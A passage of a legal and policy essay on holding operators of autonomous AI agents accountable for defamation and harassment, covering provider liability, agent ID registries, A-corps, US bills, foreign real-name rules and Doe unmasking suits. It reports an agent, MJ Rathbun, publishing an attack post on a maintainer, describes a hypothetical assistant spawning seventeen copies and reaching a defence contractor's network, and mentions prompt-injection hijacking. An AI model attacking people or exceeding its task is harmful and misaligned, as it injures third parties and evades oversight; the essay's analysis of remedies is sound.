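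Providers also say that they know nothing about the person attacked. A provider handles far too many requests for its staff to read, and it has no particular reason to think about the target before the first post appears. Starbuck could complain to Google and then sue over what its AI tools produced next. Someone whom an agent attacks only once has no such opportunity, so a public figure in that position would find it almost impossible to prove actual malice against the provider. A private individual could argue that the provider was negligent in general about the model's safeguards, but a similar argument failed in *Walters*.

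The developers' third defence is that they warn users about errors. Those warnings helped OpenAI in *Walters*, but people who read an agent's blog never see them. Henderson and colleagues add that an effective warning may make a user more liable for repeating a falsehood, because the user then knows that the text may be wrong. An agent's user is its operator, so this defence shifts blame to someone who can't be found.

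The developers' position is therefore strong before anyone complains and much weaker afterwards. Suppose the nurse learns which company's model the agent uses and sends that company the page and the hospital's letter. If the company can match the page to an account in its logs and keeps serving that account, it can no longer say that it didn't know about her or could do nothing. If the agent then repeated the accusation, a court could reasonably find the company negligent. But she has to identify the right company first, and an operator with accounts at several providers can switch the agent to another model the same day.

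## The view that every agent should be registered to an owner

Liability helps victims only if they can identify someone to sue. Even the nurse's claim against a model developer depends on finding out whose model the agent used. Supporters of registration therefore want agents to carry an agent ID, a verifiable identifier linked to a record of who is responsible for the agent. Some would also forbid an agent to act until someone has entered it in an official register.

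Shambaugh reached this view within days of the attack. Readers could hold Ars Technica to account for its invented quotations, but nobody could do the same with MJ Rathbun. Shambaugh called for policy on "AI identification, operator liability and ownership traceability", which platforms would be obliged to enforce. He thought the AI companies' own safeguards would not be enough, because they don't cover open models running on personal computers.

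Legal scholars have made a similar argument. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) observes that most work on governing AI concerns what the rules should require, and she calls for more attention to the legal infrastructure that produces and applies rules. Registering and identifying autonomous agents is one of her three examples. In the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Srinivasan also argues for mandatory traceability.

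Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, give a reason to doubt that operators will identify themselves voluntarily. Anyone who runs an agent could be sued over what it does, even if they mean no harm, so other things being equal, they would rather be hard to trace.

### How an agent ID would work

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed IDs that would each attach to a single running instance of an AI system, such as one chat session. They compared this to aircraft identification, which picks out one particular Boeing 747 and also gives access to information about others of the same type. People could use an ID to find out whom to investigate after an incident, or whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system. Chan and colleagues thought IDs were most warranted for systems that could have a large effect on the world, for example by making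 payments or contacting real people. By May 2026 the idea had broad expert support. An international meeting on AI safety in Singapore included traceable identity among its ten principles for managing the risks of agents.

A more concrete design came from a workshop in August 2026, where 25 people from universities, AI companies, industry, regulators and standards bodies met to discuss infrastructure for agents. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe the result. For an agent like MJ Rathbun, it would work roughly like this:

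1. The operator registers the agent with a third-party registry, which ties it to a legally responsible person. The registry could be private, and the scheme could start without new legislation.
2. The registry issues a pseudonymous identifier. Like a car's licence plate, it means little to a stranger, but the registry can trace it to the owner.
3. The registry also stores a profile of the agent. This lists the models it uses, the company that provides it, what it may do and who authorised that.
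4. When the agent opens an account or uploads a post, it presents the identifier. The site may ignore it, check only that it is valid, or ask for parts of the profile.
5. A neutral third party can hold the operator's name and other sensitive data. It releases them only through legal process, if the agent has caused harm.

The site also needs proof that the agent hasn't copied someone else's identifier. This is usually a digital signature, which the agent produces with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature, but forging it requires the key. Shambaugh improvised a simple version of this test when he was looking for the operator. He asked anyone claiming to be the operator to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of MJ Rathbun's accounts, which would prove that they controlled the account without revealing their name.

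The same check could enforce revocation, since every site that runs it can refuse an agent whose identifier the registry has cancelled. Hadfield and colleagues do not settle who could order a cancellation, or how quickly. A fast procedure would help victims, but it would also let an operator's enemies shut down a harmless agent with false complaints.

If the nurse's attacker had registered, the nurse would need one court order, addressed to the registry, instead of a series of orders to the host, the email company and perhaps an internet provider. The ID would lead to the owner even if the agent ran on an open-weight model with no provider's logs, or switched between several providers. It would also help with an abandoned agent, because sites could refuse its posts before anyone reached the operator. But a web page does not carry its uploader's signature, so the scheme works only if the host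 records the ID at upload and keeps it. Under the workshop's design, a host may choose not to ask for the ID.

The scheme would have helped Shambaugh less than it would help the nurse. A registry that discloses names only through legal process might have refused him the operator's name, because the post about him probably wasn't defamatory. But it could still have forwarded his complaint to the operator, who would then have known about the attack on the first day and had much less excuse for leaving the agent running.

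An ID also identifies only the registered owner, who may not have caused the harm. Someone can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in text that it reads, a technique known as prompt injection. The agent would still present its owner's ID while following the attacker's instructions. A court would still need the agent's logs to find out who gave it which instructions.

### Thin and thick identity

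Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that an ID might establish. Thin identity connects an AI's act to the human behind it, much as the rules requiring banks to know their customers connect an account to a person. Thick identity picks out the agent itself as a lasting entity with its own coherent goals.

They illustrate the difference with a story set in 2030. A man lets an AI assistant improve his slow internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and works with models from several other companies. Three months later, the FBI tells him that his home has been using a defence contractor's network. The logs show that something identified as "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved the connection, but nobody claims it, and some of the other models involved no longer exist. The thin problem is finding the person who sent that agent, while the thick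 problem includes deciding whether the seventeen copies were one agent or seventeen.

The nurse mainly needs thin identity, because she wants someone to sue. Arbel and colleagues argue that thin identity won't be enough once agents work for long periods with little supervision, because the human may be dead, abroad or unable to pay, and even a careful operator can't check every decision an agent makes. They compare a legal system that could punish only operators to one that could punish only Walmart when an employee committed murder. They want the law to penalize agents as well, which works only if the penalty falls on the right agent.

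Their solution to both problems is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. The owners would have to disclose who they are, and a sale would take effect only once it was publicly recorded. Each A-corp would have a digital key, which its AI manager could use to give other AIs limited permissions, such as spending up to $100 or reading network settings without changing them. Anything an AI did under the A-corp's identity would legally be the A-corp's act. Investigators could trace a signature back through these permissions to the company and its owners, without having to decide whether two AIs were the same agent.

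The argument that penalties would influence an A-corp is that the AIs running it need money and computing power whatever their goals, so they would try to avoid paying damages. They would also avoid sharing control with AIs that might waste the company's assets. Badly run A-corps would go out of business, leaving those that behave like single agents with consistent goals. This is a prediction about a market that doesn't yet exist. It also fits poorly with a hobbyist's coding agent, which owns almost nothing and has no competitors to drive it out of business.

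Arbel and colleagues respond to several objections:

- *Software isn't conscious, so punishing it makes no sense.* They reply that consciousness is irrelevant if an AI changes its behaviour in response to penalties.
- *Companies run by algorithms would mostly serve criminals.* The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki made this argument for banning them, and also feared that they would move to whichever country regulated them least. Arbel and colleagues reply that named owners make crime easier to trace, and that governments could deny unregistered AIs access to American markets and computing power.
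- *Limited liability would protect careless owners.* Arbel and colleagues would normally limit an owner's loss to what they had invested, partly to encourage people to use A-corps. They say existing exceptions would still reach many owners who could have prevented the harm, and they are open to removing the limit if experience shows that owners should pay more.

The third reply is the least convincing for a defamation victim. Someone who runs OpenClaw at home today has no company to shield them, so a successful claimant can go after their savings. If the agent belonged to an A-corp holding $50 in prepaid computing credit, the nurse might win and collect only $50. She could sue the owner personally for careless supervision, but she would have to prove it. Courts can also make owners liable for their company's debts, but they are reluctant to. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a man injured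 by a New York taxi sued an owner who had allegedly split his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The state's highest court held that this was not enough to make the owner personally liable. A-corps would need compulsory insurance or minimum capital to avoid the same result.

Hadfield and colleagues also caution that ordinary tort and company law may be enough to hold people accountable, and that people could use an agent's legal personality to escape liability. Lawmakers are considering the idea anyway. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has proposed a law that would create this kind of company, and a similar proposal made in Delaware in July 2026 would create an "Artificial Intelligence Company".

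### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, released a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act on 29 June 2026. He introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026).

The cybersecurity news site CyberScoop reported that the draft would create a list of agent providers that people could use to "establish human ownership" of their agents. That sounds close to what Shambaugh wanted, but Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* describes the bill's purpose as consumer protection for online commerce. Users of large platforms would gain a right to use an agent to shop, manage their accounts and post content. Platforms would have to provide an interface for these agents to connect on fair terms.

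Under the U.S. Senate discussion draft, an agent's provider must register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, before the agent can use that interface. Providers include people who run an agent for their own use. The FTC may accept a provider's own statement that it complies, and must evaluate the registration within 180 days. It can later remove a provider that breaks the rules, and platforms may refuse agents whose providers have not registered.

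The bill would probably not have applied to MJ Rathbun. It covers platforms with more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States, and it isn't clear that GitHub has that many. The agent also had its own GitHub account and used GitHub's ordinary command-line tool, so it didn't need the new interface. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine identifies a similar gap for agents that control a user's browser and appear to the site as the user.

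Registration would have done little for Shambaugh even if the bill had applied. The draft forbids an agent to manage accounts or content in ways that foreseeably harm "the user", meaning the person it works for. The agent must keep records of its actions, but it has to show them only to that user, who may have them deleted. The draft gives an injured outsider no way to find out who registered an agent. It requires agents to act with ordinary care, which might cover harm to other people, but it leaves enforcement to the FTC. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that the bill as introduced doesn't allocate losses when an agent acts without authorisation.

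The bill could even make it harder for a platform to exclude agents. It lets a platform cut off an agent that "repeatedly facilitates fraudulent or malicious activity", but a single attack on a stranger might not meet that condition.

### The Stop Rogue AI Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, responded to the break-in at Hugging Face with the Stop Rogue AI Act, which they introduced on 9 September, according to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026). The bill would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidance on how organisations can keep an inventory of every agent on their systems, verify who built and operates each one, monitor it and withdraw its access. NIST would have a year to write the guidance, according to Axios' *New bill cracks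 down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). The guidance would be voluntary for most organisations, but federal agencies and contractors would face stronger requirements.

This bill would not have covered MJ Rathbun either. The agent ran on a private individual's virtual machine, so no company or agency would have listed it in an inventory. The trade publication Forkast points out that the bill creates no private-sector mandate and no new enforcement agency. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, sells to the federal government, but the contractor rules apply to agents that contractors buy and deploy, so they probably would not require GitHub to identify its customers' agents.

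The bill could still help indirectly. An ID is useful only if many sites can read it, and NIST could supply a common format. A host that wanted to refuse unidentified agents could then use that standard. GoDaddy, which sells web addresses and hosting, supports the bill because it wants open standards for identifying which agent is acting and who is behind it.

Neither bill appears to have become law by late 2026. According to MediaPost's *Bipartisan Bill Targets AI Stealth Bots*, a third proposal, the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, would make AI web crawlers disclose their identity and purpose, but it concerns software that collects material from websites.

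### Rules in China and the European Union

China comes closest to tying an agent's posts to a person, by identifying account holders. Its Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires services that let people publish information or send messages to collect users' real identities and refuse service to anyone who won't provide them. Users can still appear under a nickname. If an agent posted from such an account, the host should have a verified name for whoever opened it, although people can evade the rule by buying accounts registered to others. Companies offering certain generative AI services to the public must also file details about the service with the government, but the filing doesn't identify who runs an individual agent built on it.

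The EU has no general register of agents. Its AI Act requires developers to design AI systems so that people know when they are dealing directly with one. Shambaugh would have learned nothing new from this, since MJ Rathbun was open about being an AI agent. The Act also creates a database of systems in high-risk uses such as recruitment and policing, but an agent that fixes bugs and writes blog posts about its work would not normally belong in it.

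Europe has some identity rules that could serve as a model. Under the DSA, larger online marketplaces must collect a trader's name, address and identity document before letting it sell to consumers, and must make reasonable efforts to check them. *Russmedia* added a duty to verify some advertisers. Neither rule applies to agents as such, but both make the site responsible for knowing who is behind an account, as Shambaugh proposed.

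### Operators who do not register

A register helps only if people use it, and the people most likely to misuse an agent have the best reason to avoid registering it. The main reply is that sites could refuse unregistered agents, so the register wouldn't depend on those people cooperating. An agent can run in secret on its owner's computer, but it has to publish something to damage anyone's reputation.

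Email provides some support for this reply. In February 2024 Google began requiring bulk senders to authenticate messages sent to Gmail addresses, and it later reported that its users were receiving 65% fewer unauthenticated messages. Senders complied because they needed to reach Gmail users. A few large hosts could put similar pressure on agent operators. But email authentication proves only which domain sent a message, and a spammer can register a domain. An agent ID has to identify a real person, which is much harder to check.

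Domain name records show how unreliable a register can be when nobody checks it properly. People who register a web address have long had to supply their contact details. In 2010 NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, examined a sample of these records for the body that oversees domain names and found only about 23% fully accurate. Many errors were probably innocent, and registrars have since tightened their checks. But a register of agents that accepts whatever people type could send the nurse to a false address, and the self-attestation in Warner's draft carries this risk. Stricter checks would stop invented names but not an operator who paid someone else to register.

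Sites also have to recognise an agent before they can refuse it. A rule that excluded unregistered agents would encourage operators to have their agents pose as people. Round-the-clock activity gave Shambaugh good evidence afterwards, but it would not have helped GitHub stop the attack. The attack went up after eight hours, about the length of a working day. A site also could not block all automated traffic. Hadfield and colleagues cite a report by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human, and much of it is useful.

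To keep out unregistered agents, a site would therefore have to ask everyone to prove that they were human or reveal who they were. Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge that having to prove this would inconvenience people, and privacy advocates have a deeper objection to giving up anonymity. The workshop's answer was to require more identification only for riskier activities, such as opening a bank account or renting AI chips. Publishing a blog post looks low-risk by that standard, although an agent can defame someone by doing so.

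American hosts also have little reason to take on this work. Section 230 protects them whether or not they know who posted something, and they would lose users by turning away unregistered agents. A voluntary scheme would therefore leave gaps wherever a free host chose not to ask who owned an agent, which is why Shambaugh's call for platform obligations is so important to the proposal. Even a legal duty would not bind hosts in countries that had not adopted one.

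Registration would work best against careless operators. They would register before anything had gone wrong, when they had little reason to give a false name and would lose access to popular sites if they refused. MJ Rathbun's operator, who says they set out to fix scientific software and did not expect an attack, may have been one of these. A stalker who programs hundreds of bots to insult someone would plan from the start to evade the register. Finding that person would still depend on the records of hosts and model providers. It might help to plant a canary, a distinctive signal, in text the agent will read, so that a provider can search its logs for it.

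## The view that anonymous speech should be protected

Defenders of anonymous speech object to a register of people who run AI agents because, even if stalkers evaded it, it would hold everyone else's names. They say people often have good reasons to publish, or to run software that publishes, anonymously, and a rule written for rogue agents would apply to all of them. A hospital worker might use an agent to compile and post records of unsafe staffing. An exile might use one to translate news that her former government bans. Either could suffer badly if the register leaked.

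Shambaugh's conduct gives this view some support. He wanted every agent to be traceable to an owner, but he offered the operator anonymity and withheld the clues he had found, because he feared a witch hunt.

People who hold this view object to making everyone identify themselves in advance so that victims can later sue a few of them. They do not usually defend libel. Volokh (2024) argues in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* that the First Amendment, the free-speech guarantee in the US Constitution, probably protects AI-generated content broadly, but that defamation law still applies to it.

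### The right to publish without a name

In *Talley v. California* (1960), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that required every handbill to carry the names and addresses of the people who produced and distributed it. A court had fined Talley $10 for handing out unsigned leaflets that urged a boycott of merchants over racial discrimination in hiring. The city said the ordinance helped it trace people responsible for fraud and libel, but the majority replied that it covered all handbills, harmless or not. The majority also observed that persecuted groups have sometimes been able to criticise oppressive laws "either anonymously or not at all". The Court did not decide whether a law aimed only at libel would be valid.

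Three justices dissented. Justice Tom Clark supported Talley's right of free speech "but not his freedom of anonymity". He noted that Congress already required newspapers using a cheaper postal rate to publish their owners' names, and that Talley had not shown that signing the leaflets would harm him.

The U.S. Supreme Court extended the right to speak anonymously in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). Margaret McIntyre had handed out leaflets against a school tax, some signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers", and Ohio fined her $100 for leaving off her name. The Court held that freedom of speech includes an author's choice to stay anonymous, whether the author fears retaliation or just wants privacy. Because the leaflets were political, Ohio had to show that its law was narrowly tailored to an overriding interest. Ohio failed to show this because it already had laws that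 punished false campaign statements directly, and the naming rule also applied to leaflets that nobody had called false. But the Court accepted that a state's interest in enforcement "might justify a more limited identification requirement".

A law that made agents print their owners' names on political posts would closely resemble Ohio's. A confidential register is harder to classify. In *Watchtower Bible & Tract Society v. Village of Stratton* (2002), the Court struck down a permit rule for door-to-door canvassers, partly because the public could inspect their applications and learn their names. A register that only a court could open would avoid that problem, but it would still cover every agent, including those that publish nothing false. Such breadth counted heavily against the laws in *Talley* and *McIntyre*. However, a court might apply a less demanding test to a blog about rejected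 code than to election leaflets.

### Words the operator neither wrote nor read

McIntyre wrote her leaflets herself. If the matplotlib operator's account is true, the operator chose neither the target nor the words, so the post may not have been the operator's speech.

In *Speech Certainty*, Austin and Levy (2025) argue that words count as speech only if the speaker knows what they are saying when they say it. A programmer who writes fixed rules can know what a program will produce. A machine-learning model derives its own rules from examples and estimates probabilities, so its developers cannot be certain of any particular output. Austin and Levy conclude that the First Amendment does not protect that output as the developers' speech.

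Their article is mainly about algorithms that rank and remove social media posts, but the principle can be applied to operators. An operator who reads and approves an agent's draft knows what they are publishing. On this theory, an operator who lets the agent publish unsupervised could not claim a right to publish its words anonymously, because they don't know what they are publishing.

The opposing argument is that people can speak through machines they do not closely control. Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo argued in 2019 that "attenuation" between a bot's creator and its speech should not change the scope of protection. On their view, an operator who sets up an agent to write about scientific software is expressing something, even without seeing each sentence. *AI outputs are not protected speech* (2024), which quotes them, rejects this view and warns that protecting AI output could have dire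 consequences for safety laws.

Austin and Levy's theory would also affect the operator's defence to a libel claim. The actual malice rule favours an operator who never read the post, but the Supreme Court created the rule to protect speech. If a court held that an unread post was nobody's speech, the operator might lose the rule's protection as well as the right to anonymity. No court appears to have decided this.

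Even if a post that the operator never read has no protection, unmasking the operator may expose protected speech. The same account can contain both posts that the agent published alone and posts that the operator wrote or approved, so identifying the operator over one post also links their name to the rest.

### Readers' rights

Several scholars argue that the First Amendment protects AI output even though AI systems have no rights. *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (Lemley, Henderson and Volokh, 2023) bases this argument mainly on users' rights to listen and to speak. *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment* (Sunstein, 2024) says that restrictions on AI may raise serious constitutional issues when they affect human speakers or readers.

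Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, bases the argument about readers on older cases. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the postal service withhold communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. The decision rested on the addressee's right to receive the material, not on the foreign publisher's rights. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Court refused to let a city hold a bookseller responsible for an obscene book even if he didn't know what was in it, because he would then have stocked fewer books and the public would have had less to read. Barthold thinks pressure on AI companies to restrict their models would harm readers in the same way.

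This is a better argument against censoring agents than against tracing them. Readers could still see an agent's posts if its owner's name were in a confidential register. They would lose something only if registration led people to stop running agents or to publish less. That is plausible for the exile and the hospital worker, but nobody has measured it.

The law on AI output is also unsettled. Barthold calls the early ruling on chatbot speech in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* contrary to law and logic. *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers* (Aswad, 2026) describes continuing disagreement among scholars.

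### The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act

A bill in Congress shows how a disclosure rule for bots could affect people who have done nothing wrong. Representative Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican, and two colleagues introduced the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, H.R. 9915, on 23 July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Lee’s bipartisan bill would create transparency standards to help thwart stealth bots* quotes Lee as saying that website operators are "left in the dark about who is accessing their systems". The Office of Rep. Laurel Lee's *Rep. Laurel Lee Introduces Bipartisan Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* lists the bill's supporters, which are mostly news publishers, along with Reddit.

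The *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, is aimed mainly at software that copies websites to supply AI companies, but its wording is much wider. It defines a bot as software that "retrieves, scans, indexes, scrapes, or otherwise accesses" a website, and expressly includes AI agents. A bot is a stealth bot if it does not disclose its identity and purpose beforehand. It might, for example, send a false user-agent string, the short text that identifies the visiting program to a website, or not disclose how it will use the page.

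The bill would forbid two things:

- using a stealth bot in a way that is reasonably likely to "damage, impair, or burden" a site's technical or commercial operation
- intentionally disguising a bot as a human visitor when it works with generative AI

The Federal Trade Commission could seek up to $53,000 for each violation. State attorneys general could also sue and claim compensation for residents, but the bill gives victims no right to sue.

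Brown (2026), in *What the proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act could mean beyond AI scraping*, lists legitimate reasons to hide an automated tool. Journalists investigate companies without warning them, security researchers look for vulnerabilities, and archives save pages before they disappear. A researcher studying personalised prices might send requests from several places to see whether a shop charges some customers more. If every request identified the study, the shop could change its behaviour during it. Brown also cites Re:Create, a group that says the bill would endanger this kind of reporting.

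The first prohibition should not affect most of this work, because a few hundred requests rarely burden a website. But a company under investigation could argue that the requests burdened its "commercial" operation, and a small newsroom might not be able to afford the dispute. The second prohibition is more troubling because it does not require harm. A journalist could violate it by having an AI agent browse an online shop while posing as an ordinary customer, even if the agent did not slow the site. Adding a harm requirement would protect most of Brown's examples, but publishers would then have to prove harm from bots they can barely detect.

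The bill would also do little for someone in Shambaugh's position. MJ Rathbun said openly that it was an AI agent, and one blog post was unlikely to burden GitHub. The bill also requires disclosure of the bot's identity and purpose, but not the name of the person who runs it. The bill was still in committee when Brown wrote in September.

### South Korea's real-name law

South Korea has tried identity checks on a national scale. From July 2007, a law required the largest websites to verify users' identities before letting them post, though readers could still see only a nickname. Lee (2012) reported in *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online* that the law followed a series of celebrity suicides that people linked to malicious comments. Sites usually checked a person's name and national registration number through a credit agency. They had to keep the records for as long as the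 post stayed up and for six months afterward, which could be indefinite. The law covered 35 websites in 2007 and 153 in 2009, after the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 daily users.

The Constitutional Court of Korea unanimously struck the law down on 23 August 2012 in *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5, Paragraph 1, Sub-paragraph 2*. The judges accepted that preventing abuse and helping victims were legitimate aims, but thought that police could often trace wrongdoers through their internet addresses and that sites could block harmful posts. They also reasoned that anyone determined to hide could use another person's name and number. Honest users might stay silent for fear of punishment, and foreigners without a registration number could not post at all. The judges added that the regulator's own research had found no significant fall in defamatory or insulting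 posts.

Other evidence is more mixed. Global Voices' *South Korea* (2012) cites a study by the regulator in which malicious comments made up 13.9% of forum messages in 2007 and fell by only 0.9 percentage points the next year. Cho and Kim, in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, found a larger effect. They counted posts containing any of 34 swear words on two political forums, one that showed nicknames and one that already showed real names. They compared the 60 days before and after the law took effect with the same period in 2006.

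| Forum and year | First 60 days | Next 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| Nicknames, 2007 (law took effect) | 5.16% | 3.71% |
| Nicknames, 2006 | 5.95% | 6.68% |
| Real names, 2007 (law took effect) | 4.66% | 4.71% |
| Real names, 2006 | 6.88% | 5.17% |

Swearing fell on the nickname forum after the law and barely changed on the real-name forum, as one would expect if identity checks made people more careful. But swearing had fallen even further on the real-name forum in 2006, when the law had not changed, so ordinary variation could explain much of the result. Cho and Kim's two analyses also gave conflicting results for frequent posters. As a group they swore less after the law, but when Cho and Kim followed individuals who had sworn before, the heaviest posters became more likely to swear again.

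These findings are a poor guide to how identity checks would affect abuse by AI agents. Swear words are a rough measure of abuse, and the false page about the nurse could contain none. The law was also meant to make people think before they typed. An operator who never reads the agent's posts doesn't stop to think before each one, although the risk of being traced might make them write safer instructions.

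The privacy risk was much clearer. In 2011 a breach at SK Communications, which ran the social network Cyworld, exposed the personal information of more than 35 million people, over half the population. Global Voices quotes a Korean report that the real-name policy had made the country's websites prime targets for hackers. The law was probably not the only cause, since Cho and Kim note that most large sites already checked identities at sign-up. The regulator also exempted social networks from the law. But the sites the law covered could not protect their users by deleting the records.

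South Korea has kept a narrower rule that requires identity checks on message boards run by public institutions. Its Constitutional Court upheld the rule 5 to 4 in 2022, as Choi reported in *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*.

### Identity escrow and proof of personhood

Supporters of traceability reply that a neutral body could hold operators' names in escrow, as the August workshop proposed, and release them only on a court's order. South Korea lacked that safeguard. According to the campaign group PSPD's *Welcoming the Constitutional Court’s Decision against Real Name Registration*, a separate law let investigators obtain users' details without a judge's approval, and the Constitutional Court dismissed a challenge to that law on the same day it struck down the real-name rule.

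In one possible design, the operator shows an identity document to a verifier. The verifier encrypts the operator's name, signs the encrypted record and deletes its own copy of the document. The agent presents this record when it opens an account. The host can check the signature and store the record but cannot read the name. If the agent later publishes the page about the nurse, she can ask a court to order the record opened.

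The verifier could split the key among a court office, the registry and a privacy regulator, so that opening the record would require any two of them. In a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key is the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. Each body receives a different point on the line. Two points are enough to draw the line and find the key, but one point is consistent with every possible key. A hacker who broke into one body's systems would therefore learn nothing about the name.

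**Proof of personhood** reveals less. An issuer checks that someone is a real person without an existing credential, perhaps by examining a passport or scanning an iris. The person can then prove to a website that they hold a valid credential without saying who they are. A well-designed system gives each person a different pseudonym on each site. This prevents sites from combining their records, but still lets a site recognise someone who tries to open a second account.

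This would help the maintainer who received 400 messages from several accounts, because the site could limit each person to one account and ban that person for good. The nurse still would not know whom to sue. The site also could not prove that a human wrote a post, because people could lend or sell their credentials or let their agents use them.

Escrow would help the nurse more, but it is riskier. The verifier sees the document before encrypting the name and could secretly keep a copy. A future government could pass a law that lets police open records without a judge. People without accepted documents might be unable to run an agent, much like the foreigners whom South Korea's system excluded.

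American courts would probably view escrow more favorably than a rule requiring names on posts, because escrow comes closer to the "more limited" requirement that *McIntyre* left open. How well it protected anonymous speakers would depend on how readily judges ordered records opened. A company could file a weak libel claim just to learn a critic's name, so the hospital worker would need the court to examine the claim before unsealing the record.

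## Can an unknown operator be found?

Judges already decide when to reveal an anonymous speaker's name, without a register or an escrow scheme. An American victim can file a Doe lawsuit, which names the unknown defendant as "John Doe", and ask for an unmasking order, which makes a company disclose who is behind an account. Lawyers began using these suits against anonymous internet posters in the 1990s. They should also work against the operator of an AI agent if at least one company involved has a record identifying the operator.

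### Saving evidence and filing suit

The nurse should first save the page, its full address and the time she saw it, ideally with a copy at an independent web archive. If the agent published through GitHub, she should also save the change history, since each change carries an author name, an email address and a time zone. Whoever makes a change can set these to anything, so they are only clues.

She should ask the host to preserve the account's records before she asks it to delete the page, because the host may erase its logs after an account closes. Model providers erase logs too. OpenAI, for example, has by default kept text sent through its API for up to 30 days. A letter requesting preservation usually doesn't oblige a company to comply if nobody is suing it, so she needs a court's help quickly.

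In federal court, neither side can normally demand evidence until both have met to plan the case, which is impossible when one of them is unknown. The nurse would therefore ask the court for permission to send subpoenas immediately, but only to identify the defendant. Some states, including Texas and Illinois, let people seek this information before they sue.

The Delaware Supreme Court's *John Doe No. 1 v. Patrick Cahill and Julia Cahill* (2005) describes how such a search proceeds. In September 2004 someone using the name "Proud Citizen" criticised Patrick Cahill, a town councillor, on a local newspaper's blog. Cahill and his wife sued in November and got permission to question the blog's owner, who gave them the IP addresses behind the posts, the numbers that identify internet connections. The addresses belonged to the cable company Comcast, so the Cahills got a second order requiring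 Comcast to name its customer. Comcast told the customer, as federal law requires of cable companies, and in January 2005 the customer asked the court to block the disclosure.

### What the victim has to prove first

In early Doe lawsuits, many internet companies handed over names without telling their customers. The New Jersey Superior Court (2001) responded with an influential test in *Dendrite v. Doe No. 3*. Dendrite, a company that served drug manufacturers, had sued over messages on a Yahoo financial board. One poster had written that the company was changing its accounting to boost its earnings and that its president was trying to sell it without success. The court told trial judges to do four things before ordering disclosure:

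1. Make the claimant try to notify the anonymous poster, including by a message on the same board, and give the poster time to object.
2. Make the claimant identify the exact statements at issue.
3. Check that the claimant has a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence on each element to win if nobody contradicts it.
4. Weigh the strength of that case and the need for the name against the poster's right to speak anonymously.

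Dendrite got permission to identify two posters but not two others. It appealed one of the refusals and lost because it had not shown that the poster's messages harmed it.

In *Cahill*, the trial judge required only a good-faith basis for the claim. The Delaware Supreme Court thought this too easy to satisfy, because people could sue just to identify their critics and take revenge. It instead required enough evidence to survive summary judgment, the stage at which a judge can end a case that the evidence could not support at trial. It kept *Dendrite*'s notice rule but dropped the final balancing step as unnecessary. The posts had called Cahill paranoid and referred to his "obvious mental deterioration". The court ordered the trial judge to dismiss the case.

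Other American courts have used different standards, ranging from good faith up to a prima facie case. Gleicher (2008) compared them in the *Yale Law Journal* and proposed a single standard for all Doe subpoenas.

Shambaugh would probably have failed under either *Dendrite* or *Cahill*, because most of the post about him was speculation about his motives, much like the remarks about Cahill. The nurse should pass, because she can give the judge the page, the hospital's letter and a sworn statement that the accusation is false. If the court follows *Dendrite* and asks about harm, evidence that a colleague or employer believed the accusation would also help.

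The claimant has no direct evidence of the operator's fault. The Delaware Supreme Court did not require public figures to prove actual malice at this stage, because they may be unable to show what an unknown person knew. It required evidence only on matters within the claimant's control. The same reasoning should excuse a private claimant from proving that an unknown operator supervised an agent carelessly.

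A harassment victim might face a less demanding test. In the New Jersey Superior Court case *Warren Hospital v. John Does* (2013), someone had hacked into a hospital's internal network and sent defamatory messages to its staff. The judges held that the trial court should not have applied *Dendrite* strictly to protect the alleged hackers. The maintainer who received 400 messages could argue by analogy that her complaint is about conduct rather than opinions. The analogy is imperfect because sending messages through ordinary accounts is not hacking.

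When the poster is an agent, a notice sent to its blog or mailbox under the notice rule may reach only the agent, which could reply or write another post about the victim. An operator who has told the agent not to ask for guidance may never see the notice. A court would probably still accept it as a reasonable effort. If the notice does reach the operator, the operator has time to delete the agent's files before anyone knows whom to punish for destroying them.

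### Following the records

The first company to receive an unmasking order can rarely name the operator. Each company's records usually point to another company, so the nurse might have to ask several.

| Company | What it may hold | What that could lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Email address, IP addresses and sign-in times | The email company, and whoever supplied the connection |
| Internet provider | The customer using an IP address at a given time | A household or business |
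| Cloud company | Billing details for a rented machine | The person who paid for it |
| Email company | Recovery phone number, sign-in records | A phone company or another connection |
| Payment company | Cardholder's name and address | The operator, or someone whose card the operator used |
| Model provider | Account and payment details, prompts and outputs | The operator, and evidence of what they told the agent |

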